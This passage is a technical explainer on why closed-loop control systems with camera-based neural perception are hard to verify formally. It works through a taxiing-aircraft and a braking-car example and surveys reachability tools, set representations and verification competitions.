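# Why closed-loop systems with neural perception are hard to verify: millions of pixels against a few semantic parameters

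## The closed loop and what it means to verify it

A closed-loop control system measures its own situation and acts on the measurement, which changes what it measures next. A thermostat is one example. In the systems this report covers, the measurement comes from a camera, and a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, set by training on examples) turns each image into an estimate of the vehicle's position or directly into an action. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that no run from any permitted start breaks a stated requirement.

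Control engineers have mature methods for verifying a closed loop when the controller receives a few exact numbers. When it receives images, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the problem "remains largely open". Much of the difficulty arises because an image contains far more numbers than are needed to describe the scene. Two examples of such a loop recur in the literature: an aircraft rolling down a runway and a car braking for an obstacle.

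### Once round the loop

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet, the perception network of an aircraft that began as an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway and returns the plane's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller then steers the plane using those two numbers.

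Much of the academic work uses a simulated system similar to that one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a Cessna 208B taxiing on a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on the right wing takes one image per second, and a run fails if the aircraft strays more than 10 metres from the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses the same setting, with the steering law and equations of motion given below.

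The state consists of two numbers, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. The camera records an image, and the perception network returns estimates p̂ and θ̂. The steering law turns these into an angle φ for the wheel:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

With a perfect network the hats drop off and φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft then moves:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed, 5 m/s, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m, so v/L is 1 per second. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses a time step Δt of 0.05 s, and the controller updates φ once a second, so each steering angle lasts for twenty steps.

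The steering law uses metres for the offset and degrees for the angles. If the angles were in radians, an offset of 4 metres would give a wheel angle of about 170 degrees. The second update gives the change of heading in radians, which has to be converted back to degrees.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline and points 5° outward, and the network estimates both values correctly. The steering angle is −0.74 × 4 − 0.44 × 5 = −5.16°. In one step of the loop, which lasts a twentieth of a second, the offset grows by 5 × 0.05 × sin 5° ≈ 0.022 m, to 4.022 m. The heading changes by 0.05 × tan(−5.16°) ≈ −0.0045 radians, or −0.26°, to 4.74°.

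The wheel keeps its angle for nineteen more. When the camera takes its next picture, the aircraft is at 4.22 m, slightly further out than before, but its nose has turned to −0.17° and it is about to drift back. The new picture shows a different view of the runway because the controller steered in response to the previous one.

The braking car is simpler because it moves in a straight line. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) gave it a network that detects obstacles ahead and required it to stay more than 5 metres away from them. In the version Cai and colleagues study, the state is the distance to a stopped vehicle and the car's own speed, and the car must stop before the distance reaches zero. One network estimates the distance from the image. A second network takes that estimate and the true speed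 and outputs a braking command between 0 and 1, twenty times a second in the standard setting.

In the physical units that Akinwande and colleagues read off the released model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² with the brake off and by a further 5.40 m/s² with the brake fully on. From 20 m/s, it therefore stops in roughly 25 metres under full braking, or roughly 79 metres if the network never brakes. At starting distances between these, whether the car stops in time depends on how much the network brakes in response to the images.

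Both systems fit one formula. Apart from a term for outside disturbances, Akinwande and colleagues write a step of the loop as

next(s) = s + δ(F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)))

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- s is the state, a list of n numbers.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light and the weather.
- h is the camera map, which turns s and ξ into an image.
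- u is the whole controller, from image to action. It contains the perception network and, for the aircraft, the steering law too.
- B is a matrix that directs the action to the part of the state it influences.
- F(s) is the rate at which the state would change without any action.
- δ is the length of the step.

For the aircraft, F(s) is (v sin θ, 0), the action is (v/L) tan φ, and B is (0, 1) because steering turns the aircraft without shifting it sideways. For the car, F(s) is (−speed, −2.53) and B is (0, −5.40). The car's controller receives the speed as well as the image.

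An engineer can write down nearly all of this, including u, which is large but whose weights are all known. The exception is h, for which nobody has a formula. If the controller could observe the state directly, h(s, ξ) would equal s whatever ξ was, and the existing methods would apply. But a real camera can produce many images of the same state. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention lighting, weather and temporary sensor failures as reasons why the same position on the taxiway can look different from one moment to the next. So next(s) is a set of states, one for each possible ξ, though some of them may coincide.

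### Reachable sets, and searching for a bad run

A safety proof centers on the reachable set, which contains all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Cai and colleagues define this set step by step, so that a state is reachable at step k if some permitted starting state and some sequence of surrounding conditions lead to it after k steps. The definition does not limit how conditions change between steps, so the sun could jump from one position in the sky to another. This makes safety harder to prove, but a successful proof also covers conditions that change gradually, as they do on an ordinary afternoon, provided that the model includes those conditions.

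Requirements on the loop come in two kinds. An avoid requirement is that the reachable set never touches a given set of unsafe states. For the simulated aircraft, these are the states where p exceeds 10 m on either side. A reach requirement is that every run enters a goal set at some point. The car has one of each, since its speed must reach zero and its distance must never reach zero. Katz and colleagues also want the aircraft to move towards the centre of the runway, which staying inside the edges does not ensure.

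For the Boeing system, Păsăreanu and colleagues took two avoid requirements from their industrial partner, which limit the offset to 8 metres and the heading to 35 degrees. They computed the probability of ever violating each requirement, whereas most other studies determine only whether a requirement holds.

A reachable set usually contains infinitely many states and has an awkward shape, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into small cells. For each cell, they bound the steering angles the controller can issue there and mark every cell the aircraft might enter next. If none of the marked cells is unsafe, the aircraft is safe. Otherwise, either a real run reaches an unsafe cell or the bounds were too loose, and the computation doesn't show which, so Katz and colleagues call such starting cells inconclusive.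 The excess also tends to grow, because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous one.

Falsification, as Dreossi and colleagues define it, means finding an initial state and a sequence of inputs that make the system violate its specification. One such run proves that the modelled system is unsafe, but a search that finds none does not prove it safe, however long it ran. Julian and colleagues simulated 400 random runs of their controller, all of which ended close to the centreline, and then found small disturbances to the images that sent the aircraft off the taxiway. Falsification therefore complements over-approximation, which can prove a system safe but cannot prove it unsafe. When neither method succeeds for a starting state, whether the system is safe from that state remains unknown.

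The aircraft rolls continuously, but its steering angle jumps whenever the controller responds to a new image. Control theorists call a system that combines continuous motion with discrete switches a hybrid system, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, say that autonomous vehicles and their controllers need to be modelled as hybrid systems. The update rules above simplify this by describing the aircraft only at the ticks of a clock. With ticks 0.05 s apart, the aircraft rolls 25 centimetres between them, so little can happen unobserved, but with ticks a second apart it would roll 5 metres.

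### What goes into a proof

Seshia and colleagues reduce formal verification to three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E, and if not, it typically produces a run that shows the violation. For the taxiing aircraft, S contains the perception network, the steering law and the equations of motion. Φ requires p to stay within 10 metres. E must cover the camera map and the range of conditions ξ.

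A proof therefore holds relative to E. If E contains only clear mornings, the proof does not cover fog, however rigorous it is otherwise. Akinwande and colleagues write that a guarantee carries over to the real system to the extent that the model of the sensor and the scene is faithful.

This dependence did little harm in the field's classic successes. Seshia and colleagues give the example of device drivers, the programs a computer uses to operate its hardware. A driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface, so the verifier can let the environment do anything the interface permits. The resulting model includes more behaviour than will ever occur, which is acceptable as long as the proof still succeeds.

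Making E this permissive doesn't work with a camera. If E permits every possible array of pixels at every step, most of the arrays are noise, but some would presumably make the network steer toward the grass, and then the verifier could prove nothing about any aircraft. Seshia and colleagues similarly expect over-approximate models of city traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They also doubt that anyone could list all the variables such a model needs. So E has to exclude the noise but include every picture the camera might really take, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

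### Why the requirement belongs to the whole loop

Verifying the network alone is also hard, because it is difficult to state formally what the network should do. A natural requirement would be that it recognise a runway, or that it report a car 5 metres ahead whenever there is one. Cai and colleagues explain the difficulty for the second requirement. The image depends on the distance, but also on the other car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no mathematical description covers all the images that show a car 5 metres ahead.

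Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the entire system, end to end, without an exact specification for the learned component. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and does not mention neural networks. They accept that a specification for the component is still useful for testing, but think an approximate one, inferred from observed behaviour, would be enough.

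Besides being convenient, this choice makes sense because a wrong estimate is dangerous only if the loop fails to recover from it. Suppose the aircraft is again at 4 m and 5°, and the network estimates the heading correctly but the offset as 0. The steering angle is then −2.2° instead of −5.16°. A second later the aircraft is at 4.34 m, compared with 4.22 m under a correct estimate, and still points 2.8° outward. A single correct estimate is then enough to turn it back.

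Now suppose the aircraft is at 9.5 m, pointing 10° outward. If the network estimates the state correctly, the aircraft turns back at about 9.90 m, just inside the edge. If the network again underestimates the offset by 4 m, the aircraft is at 10.02 m after one second and has left the runway. The error is the same size as in the earlier case, so a test of the network alone would score the two alike.

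Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, make the same observation about a fast drone, for which a given misreading matters far more near a wall than in an empty hallway. This dependence on the situation also limits what one can conclude from the most common kind of network verification, which proves that small changes to the pixels of a given image cause only small changes in the output. Julian and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show how much disturbance the vehicle can safely tolerate. When Dreossi and colleagues find a misclassified image in their search, they count it as a failure only if the mistake can lead to a violation by the whole system.

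The system can also fail when perception is correct. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from an obstacle, will hit it whatever the network outputs, because it needs about 25 metres to stop. To separate such cases from failures caused by the network, Chakraborty and Bansal compute the unsafe starting states twice, once with the actual network and once with a hypothetical one that estimates the state perfectly, and attribute the difference to perception.

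A proof of a system-level requirement applies only to one combination of network, steering law and vehicle, so changing any of them invalidates it. Although the appearance of the runway is no longer part of the requirement, the environment model still has to specify which images the camera can deliver when the aircraft is 4 metres out and pointing 5 degrees away.

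## How many numbers an image holds and how few describe the scene

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each of which stores three values, for red, green and blue. Each value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. For the braking car, Dreossi and colleagues use the example of an image 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, which holds 1000 × 600 × 3 = 1.8 million values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so pixel space, the set of all possible images of this size, has 256^1,800,000 members, or about 10^4,300,000.

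A closed loop also processes many images in a row. From 20 m/s, the car needs about 2.5 seconds to stop under full braking. At twenty images a second, its network processes 50 images in that time. At this image size, that is 90 million values, while the state consists of two numbers throughout. Even the smaller image in Chakraborty and Bansal's version of the taxiing aircraft, at 360 × 200 pixels, has 216,000 values.

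### What it takes to describe the scene

Chakraborty and Bansal describe the aircraft with three state variables, adding position along the runway to the offset and heading used in the two-variable versions. Position doesn't directly affect how offset and heading change, but it does change the view, and they found that the set of unsafe starting states depended heavily on where along the runway the aircraft began. A model with two state variables has to count position among the surrounding conditions ξ instead. That lowers n, the number of state variables, but k, the number of semantic parameters, stays the same because the image still depends on offset, heading and position.

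With three variables, it is feasible to try a great many states. Chakraborty and Bansal use a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of states, just over a million in total, and take the simulator's image at each one. A grid over pixel space with only two levels for each of the 216,000 values would have 2^216,000 points, a number with about 65,000 digits.

A street scene needs more parameters than a runway scene. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, defines 14 numbers for weather and light: two for the sun's position, three for fog, three for how the air scatters light, and one each for clouds, rain, puddles, wetness, wind and dust. CARLA's *Python API reference* also lists a location, rotation, velocity, angular velocity and acceleration for each vehicle, with three numbers for each quantity. A still picture depends mainly on location and rotation, so two cars under variable weather take 6 + 6 + 14 =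 26 parameters. Adding both cars' velocities and angular velocities makes 38. Published experiments usually vary far fewer, often between three and six.

Most of the weather parameters change only the image. According to the documentation of Scenic, a programming language for describing simulated scenes, CARLA's values for clouds, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, and wind has no effect on the car's physics. These parameters therefore belong to ξ and do not enter the equations of motion. This simplifies verification, but on a real road a puddle also lengthens the braking distance, so a faithful model would also need the puddle value in the dynamics.

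A count of 26 or 38 depends on what the analyst chooses to vary. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists 41 further settings for the camera alone, including the field of view, the lens distortion and the white balance. An engineer can usually treat these as constants, since the vehicle carries one particular camera. Automatic exposure is harder to treat this way because the simulated camera adapts to brightness at a limited speed, so a picture taken just after the car leaves a tunnel differs from one taken at the same spot a few seconds later. The analyst then has to add the current exposure as a parameter or have the model allow every exposure at every state.

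The simulator stores far more than these settings. It has a mesh (a surface made of small triangles) for each building and tree, and textures, the pictures it wraps around the meshes. One texture of 1024 × 1024 pixels contains more than 3 million colour values, over twice the 1.44 million in an 800 × 600 image from CARLA's default camera. The lighting also depends on more than the 14 weather numbers. According to a comment in CARLA's weather code, the stored skies had multipliers for indirect light that "flatten shadows and differ per map". The sun's multiplier was 0.3 in the standard sky and 3 in one of the towns.

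All this material stays fixed while the analyst varies the 26 parameters, so a proof over them covers only one town with one set of textures. If someone repaints the lane markings, the simulator draws different images from the same 26 numbers.

### A thin, curved surface in pixel space

An image is a point in pixel space, which has one coordinate per colour value. If one parameter varies, such as the aircraft's offset from the centreline, the point moves along a curve. Varying two parameters sweeps out a surface, and varying k parameters sweeps out a set with at most k dimensions, provided that a small change in a parameter causes a correspondingly small change in the image. The set can have fewer than k dimensions because some parameters don't change the image. For example, the speed of the braking car doesn't show in a still image without motion blur.

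When k is smaller than d, the number of values in the image, such a set has no volume in pixel space, just as a sheet of zero thickness has no volume in a room. Real pixel values are whole numbers, so we can also count the possible images. If each of the 26 parameters has 1,000 distinguishable settings, there are 10^78 combinations, and the simulator can produce at most 10^78 images. There are about 10^3,470,000 possible arrays of 800 × 600 colour pixels, so filling in pixels at random has practically no chance of ever producing one of the simulator's images.

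CARLA's colour camera can add grain to its images, and a real sensor produces noise of its own. If this noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it can push an image a short distance off the surface in any direction, so the images a camera can produce form a thin layer around the surface.

The surface is also curved, which makes it hard to enclose. On a flat sheet, the point halfway between any two points is also on the sheet. But averaging two photographs of a runway, one taken 4 metres left of the centreline and one 4 metres right, gives a picture with two faint centrelines, which the camera could not record from any position.

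### An eight-pixel camera

An invented camera small enough to write out in full makes these properties easier to check. It has a single row of eight pixels and looks at a wall that is white on the left and black on the right. The edge lies at position p, measured in pixel widths from the left end of the row, so p runs from 0 to 8. White counts as 1 and black as 0. A pixel that the edge cuts through gets a grey value equal to the white share of its width. Some of the images are:

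| Edge position p | Image |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3.4 | 1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Here d is 8 and k is 1. As p grows from 0 to 8, the image moves along a path in eight-dimensional space. It moves parallel to one axis until a pixel is fully white, then turns at a right angle and moves parallel to the next. The path has length 8, but its ends, the all-black row and the all-white row, are only √8 ≈ 2.8 apart in a straight line.

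If the edge may lie only on the borders of pixels, including the two ends of the row, there are exactly 9 images. If a verifier encloses them in a box, it keeps only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Every pixel is black in some of the 9 images and white in others, so every range is 0 to 1. The smallest box therefore contains all 2^8 = 256 black-and-white rows, including 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which has seven edges instead of one. A row of 800 pixels, the width of CARLA's default image, has 801 valid images, and the smallest box around them contains about 10^241 black-and-white rows.

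The box gives each pixel the correct range but omits the relation between pixels. In a valid row, no pixel is brighter than its left neighbour. Adding that rule to the box removes all 247 invalid black-and-white rows. Some invalid grey rows remain, such as the one with all eight values at 0.5, which obeys the rule but shows no edge. Any shape with flat sides and no dents that contains the all-black and all-white rows must contain this grey row, because it lies halfway between them.

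### Why a ball of pixel noise is the wrong set

Much of the research on verifying neural networks starts from a single given image instead of describing all valid ones. Researchers check whether the output stays the same when every pixel changes independently by at most a small amount ε. The images within this limit form an ε-ball, which is shaped like a box because each pixel varies independently. A network that passes this check is locally robust at that image.

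For the eight-pixel camera, the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around the image with the edge at p = 3 contains the rows 1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which belong to p = 3.1 and p = 2.9. It also contains 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, which no edge position produces. Most images in the ball are ones the camera never produces, and the ball covers edge shifts of only a tenth of a pixel.

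Enlarging the ball doesn't help. Including a half-pixel shift requires ε = 0.5, and a ball of that size also contains the uniformly grey row. The network would then have to output an edge position of about p = 3 for an image with no edge. A shift of one whole pixel changes one value from 0 to 1, so including it requires ε = 1, and the ball then contains every possible image.

A real camera needs to turn only very slightly for this to happen. CARLA's default camera has a 90-degree field of view across 800 pixels. With an ideal lens, turning the camera by an angle α shifts a distant object near the middle of the picture by about 400 × tan α pixels. One degree shifts it by 7 pixels, so a seventh of a degree moves a sharp edge by one pixel. In the worked example of the taxiing aircraft, the nose turned by about 5 degrees between two pictures, which would shift the far end of the runway by some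 36 pixels with this camera.

Local robustness is still worth proving because it limits how much sensor noise, or an attacker who can alter each pixel slightly, can change the estimate. The camera's images form a thin layer around a surface, so a complete analysis would need the surface to cover changes in the scene and a small ball around each of its points to cover the noise. The ball alone leaves out the changes that the vehicle causes by moving.

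For scene changes that do have simple formulas, researchers have replaced the ball with a better set. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, study changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. They write each of these features as a function f(x, δ) that takes an image x and an amount δ and returns the altered image. The set to verify consists of all f(x, δ) with δ between 0 and some limit. Each feature adds one dimension to this set, however many pixels the image has.

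When a feature such as brightness changes, one number δ determines the change in every pixel. Suppose a network detects an edge when two neighbouring pixels differ by at least 0.55, and their values are 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the brightness by up to 0.1 adds the same amount to both, so the difference stays at 0.6 and the network still detects the edge. The smallest box around these images lets the first pixel vary from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second from 0.2 to 0.3 independently. The box therefore includes the pair 0.8 and 0.3, which differ by only 0.5. A verifier that uses the box reports a failure that no change of brightness can cause. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen say that enclosing a feature's images in the smallest ball leads to too many such false alarms.

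One remedy, taken from earlier work, is to add the formula for the feature to the network as an extra first layer, so that the verifier starts from δ instead of the pixels. This alone wasn't enough for deep networks and large changes, so the program VeeP also splits the range of δ into pieces and verifies each one separately. Halving the range of δ gives two pieces, whereas halving the range of every value in an 800 × 600 image would give 2^1,440,000. VeeP uses the results for earlier pieces to choose the size of the next. Within a limit of 90 minutes, it verified on average at least 96% of the largest range of δ that could be proved, compared with 73% for pieces of equal size.

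Those experiments tested networks that classify photographs. Changing the brightness is also an easy case because the new image can be computed from the original. When an aircraft moves a metre sideways, the new image shows parts of the scene that were not in the old one, and no formula applied to the old pixels can produce them.

### Saying which images a proof should cover

We can write down the set of valid images for the eight-pixel camera because we made up the rule that determines them, but nobody has such a rule for photographs of a road.

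*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) separates the problem of specifying a requirement from the problem of scaling verification to large networks. The paper examines a network that Audi had developed as a standby system, which reads a camera image and returns the next point the car should drive to and its orientation there. A typical requirement is that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Scaling is difficult because the image has up to millions of pixels and the network has many layers. Specification is difficult because "the road bends strongly to the right" would have to be written as constraints on pixel values, which Cheng and colleagues consider practically impossible.

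A faster computer would help verification scale, but it wouldn't prevent useless counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues report that when verification starts from all possible pixel values, it always produces counterexamples, and that experts reject them because the images, some without any texture, look so unlike anything a camera records.

They get around the specification problem by learning the missing definition. People label training images according to whether the road bends to the right, and a second, small network learns to reproduce the labels. Its inputs are the values that the Audi network computes in one of its last layers, where few numbers remain, rather than the image itself. The verifier then looks for a combination of values in that layer for which the small network's output is "right-hand bend" and the Audi network steers left. If no such combination exists, no image can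 produce one, because every image passes through that layer. The verifier can also ignore all the earlier layers, which eases the scaling problem.

The analysis still needs bounds on the values that can occur in the chosen layer. Bounds calculated from all possible pixel values are safe, but they admit the unrealistic images again. Cheng and colleagues instead record the range of values that occur on the training images and assume that values on the road will stay within it. The images came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. While the car is driving, a monitor checks this assumption and raises a warning when a value falls outside the range.

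The minimum and maximum of each value often gave bounds that were too loose, as they do for the eight-pixel camera. In some cases, the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring values in the layer were also recorded, which restores part of the relation between values that a box loses.

With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved under the stated assumptions that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. For another property, whether there is traffic in the adjacent lane, the small network did barely better than random guessing. They attribute this to a network's tendency to discard information its output doesn't depend on before it reaches the last layers.

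The proofs also depend on the small network. If it misses some right-hand bends, the verifier never examines those images. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ (gamma) and claim only a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, provided that the Audi network behaves safely on any training images the small network misses. Estimating γ takes a labelled sample of the images the car will meet in use, so the guarantee still depends on how well that sample represents the unknown set of valid images.

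The requirement on the Audi network also concerns one image at a time, and "bends to the right" is a coarse description. To prove a property of the taxiing aircraft's closed loop, verification would require identifying which images belong to a cell with an offset between 4.0 and 4.1 metres and a heading between 5.0 and 5.1 degrees, and doing the same for thousands of other cells. Training a classifier for each cell is hardly practical. Starting from the semantic parameters avoids the classifiers, because a cell's images are by definition those that the camera map h produces from it. However, a simulator can compute h for only one setting of the parameters at a time, and a cell contains infinitely many settings.

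## Why reachability and hybrid-systems tools fail on images

Tools for ordinary control systems also have to handle infinitely many states at once. They store a finite description of the whole set, such as a list of cells or a formula, and compute with that instead of with single states. Each family of tools uses a different kind of description and fails on images at a different point.

### Grids

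Katz and colleagues divide the offset and the heading into 128 bins each, which gives a grid of 128² = 16,384 cells. They note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their controller reads a grey image of only 8 × 16 pixels, shrunk from the simulator's picture. A grid over those 128 pixel values, with 128 bins for each, would have 128^128 cells, or about 5 × 10^269.

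Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method that Chakraborty and Bansal use, stores a value V at each grid point. V is the smallest safety margin that a run from that state will ever have, and a state is unsafe if its V is zero or less. For the aircraft, the margin is 10 − |p| metres, so in the earlier example the aircraft that starts at 9.5 m and turns back at 9.90 m has V = 0.10. The computation starts by setting V to the margin at each grid point. It then works backwards in time, updating V at each point from the values around it, according to the direction in which the closed loop moves the state from that point.

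The update needs the controller's action only at the grid points, so Chakraborty and Bansal could render one image per point without having to describe a set of images. But they didn't check the states between the points, so their result approximates the unsafe set and may miss part of it. The grid also quickly becomes too large to fit in memory. With six state variables instead of three, the same spacing would take about 10^12 points. DeepReach, which stores V in a neural network instead of a grid, extended the method to tens of state dimensions (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, *Bridging Dimensions*, 2023), but an image has thousands or millions of dimensions.

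Since the safety requirement concerns only the state, a verifier could put the grid over the state rather than the pixels. This works if it can bound the actions the controller may take in each cell. When the controller reads the state, the cell is itself the set of inputs. But a controller that reads images could receive any image the camera could take from that cell, and a grid over states does not describe that set of images.

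### Sets that pass through the network

Other tools describe a set of inputs with a formula and push the set through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

The simplest description is a box, which stores the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The braking car's image has 1.8 million values, so its box has 3.6 million numbers, which any laptop can hold. To find the highest possible weighted sum, the verifier takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight.

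A zonotope also records how values vary together. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, write it as a centre plus m generators:

x = c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ, with every α between −1 and 1

Here c and each g have one entry per pixel. If a generator is positive at two pixels, raising its α brightens both. A weighted sum maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, since the verifier only has to apply the weights to c and each g. The ReLU causes error when its input could be positive or negative. The verifier then encloses the ReLU's bent graph in a parallelogram, which adds a generator.

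A program stores the set as one list of numbers for the centre and one for each generator. If every pixel varies independently, the set needs as many generators as the image has values. An image with 1.8 million values therefore needs 1.8 million generators with 1.8 million entries each, which is about 3.2 × 10^12 entries, or 13 terabytes at four bytes per entry. At the input, each generator changes only one value, so nearly all the entries are zero and the program can store them compactly. The network's layers then spread each pixel's influence over many neurons, and the zero entries become nonzero.

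Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and generators, but its coefficients α must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of each varying freely between −1 and 1. Star sets can describe shapes that no zonotope can, but finding the largest value of a single neuron requires solving an optimisation problem. An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and generators are images, so a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across a picture, can process each of them separately.

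Many tools use Taylor models for the vehicle's motion. A Taylor model is a polynomial in a few variables plus an interval that contains the error. For example, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 to within 0.0003 when θ is within half a radian of zero. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 10 coefficients in two variables, 366,145 in 128 variables, and about 10^18 in 1.8 million.

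Current tools use these descriptions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools for closed loops with neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose coefficients α may also be multiplied together. JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the motion, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network. immrax uses intervals and linear bounds.

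### Splitting every ReLU into two cases

A verifier can avoid the error at a ReLU by treating positive and negative inputs separately. The output equals the input when the input is positive and is 0 when it is negative. Both cases are linear, so the verifier can solve each one exactly. But N units whose input sign is undecided produce up to 2^N combinations of cases. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

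Networks that read images have many more units. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, study small controllers that read a grey image of 96 × 96 pixels. The layer sizes they give add up to 9,856 ReLUs, of which 9,216 are in the first layer. If all were undecided, there would be about 10^2967 cases. By comparison, the cruise controller in Sasaki and colleagues' report has five layers of 20 neurons.

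In practice, most units have a fixed sign if the set of inputs is small enough. Modern verifiers therefore start with bounds that need little computation and split into cases only when those bounds are inconclusive. α,β-CROWN works this way, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For smaller networks, it can also pass the remaining cases to an optimiser that represents each one by a yes-or-no variable.

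### Why the number of pixels is not the whole problem

These counts suggest that images are simply too large to verify. But verifiers process whole images routinely when the set of images is simple.

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest for programs that verify neural networks outside any control loop. Ladner and colleagues describe a typical task as one image, a noise limit ε and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won. The networks included classifiers for the photo collections CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a vision transformer, and VGG-16, whose standard input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. That is 150,528 values, over a thousand times as many as in Katz and colleagues' runway image.

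Linear bounds make this possible. α,β-CROWN works backwards from an output to find two linear functions of the pixels, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. Each function has one coefficient per pixel, so for a single output a 1.8-million-value image needs 3.6 million coefficients instead of 3.2 × 10^12 entries. When every pixel may vary by up to ε, the largest value of a linear function is its value at the given image plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The computation for this last step grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but bounding the neurons inside the network takes more computation.

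Sets with few independent directions are also manageable. Luo and Liu verify networks that locate landmarks in an image, such as points on an aircraft parked at an airport. Their input set contains every weighted average of one image and a few altered copies of it. With ten altered copies and 1.8 million values per image, the set can be stored as 11 images, or about 20 million numbers. ImageStars also stay small when they hold few generator images, because their size depends on that number.

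Neither kind of set covers the images a moving camera records. The ball of noise leaves out nearly all motion, and a weighted average of photographs from different positions is not the photograph from a position in between. A zonotope also needs at least one generator for each pixel an edge crosses, although a single number p describes the movement. In the eight-pixel camera, moving the edge across two pixels changes first one pixel and then the other, so the zonotope needs at least two generators. If the edge crosses 800 pixels, it needs at least 800.

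Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 ARCH-COMP contest for closed-loop systems, which had 12 benchmarks. In all of them, the network receives the state of the vehicle or machine as numbers. The network for avoiding collisions between aircraft reads three numbers. The controllers for a cart with a rotating weight and for a simple car model each deal with four state variables. The cruise controller reads five numbers: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and their relative speed. The braking car in this literature has a similar job but has to work out the distance from an image.

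CORA and NNV have competed in both VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP. CORA came sixth in VNN-COMP 2026 and was one of the four closed-loop tools in ARCH-COMP the same year. NNV came fifth in VNN-COMP 2026 and was one of the five closed-loop tools in ARCH-COMP 2025, according to the proceedings, *ARCH25* (2025). So a single tool can already analyse both image networks and control loops, but combining the two abilities still doesn't verify a loop with a camera in it.

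### What Verisig and NNV need from a controller

Tools for hybrid systems require a neural controller's input to be a few numbers that are a known function of the state. This function is very simple in ARCH-COMP, where the network's input is either the state itself, sampled at fixed intervals, or quantities computed directly from it, such as the difference between two positions.

Verisig shows why the number of inputs and neurons matters. It rewrites the controller as a hybrid system and joins it to the hybrid system that describes the vehicle. This is possible for networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ that satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). A solver for differential equations can then compute a layer's outputs the same way it computes the vehicle's motion. But each neuron in the layer adds at least one variable to the system, and the first layer of even a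 small image controller can have 9,216 neurons, far too many for a solver built for a handful of variables.

*Bridging Dimensions* says that NNV, Verisig and two similar programs, Sherlock and ReachNN*, are limited to controllers with low-dimensional inputs such as position and velocity. It says these controllers typically have several layers with dozens of neurons, whereas a network that takes images as input may have hundreds of layers with thousands of neurons.

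A faster solver would ease that problem, but the tools would still need a known function. Treating each pixel as another state variable would require an equation of motion for each one, and *Bridging Dimensions* calls these dynamics impractical to describe. The equations would also have to determine what enters the edge of the image when the aircraft turns.

### The missing link in the chain of sets

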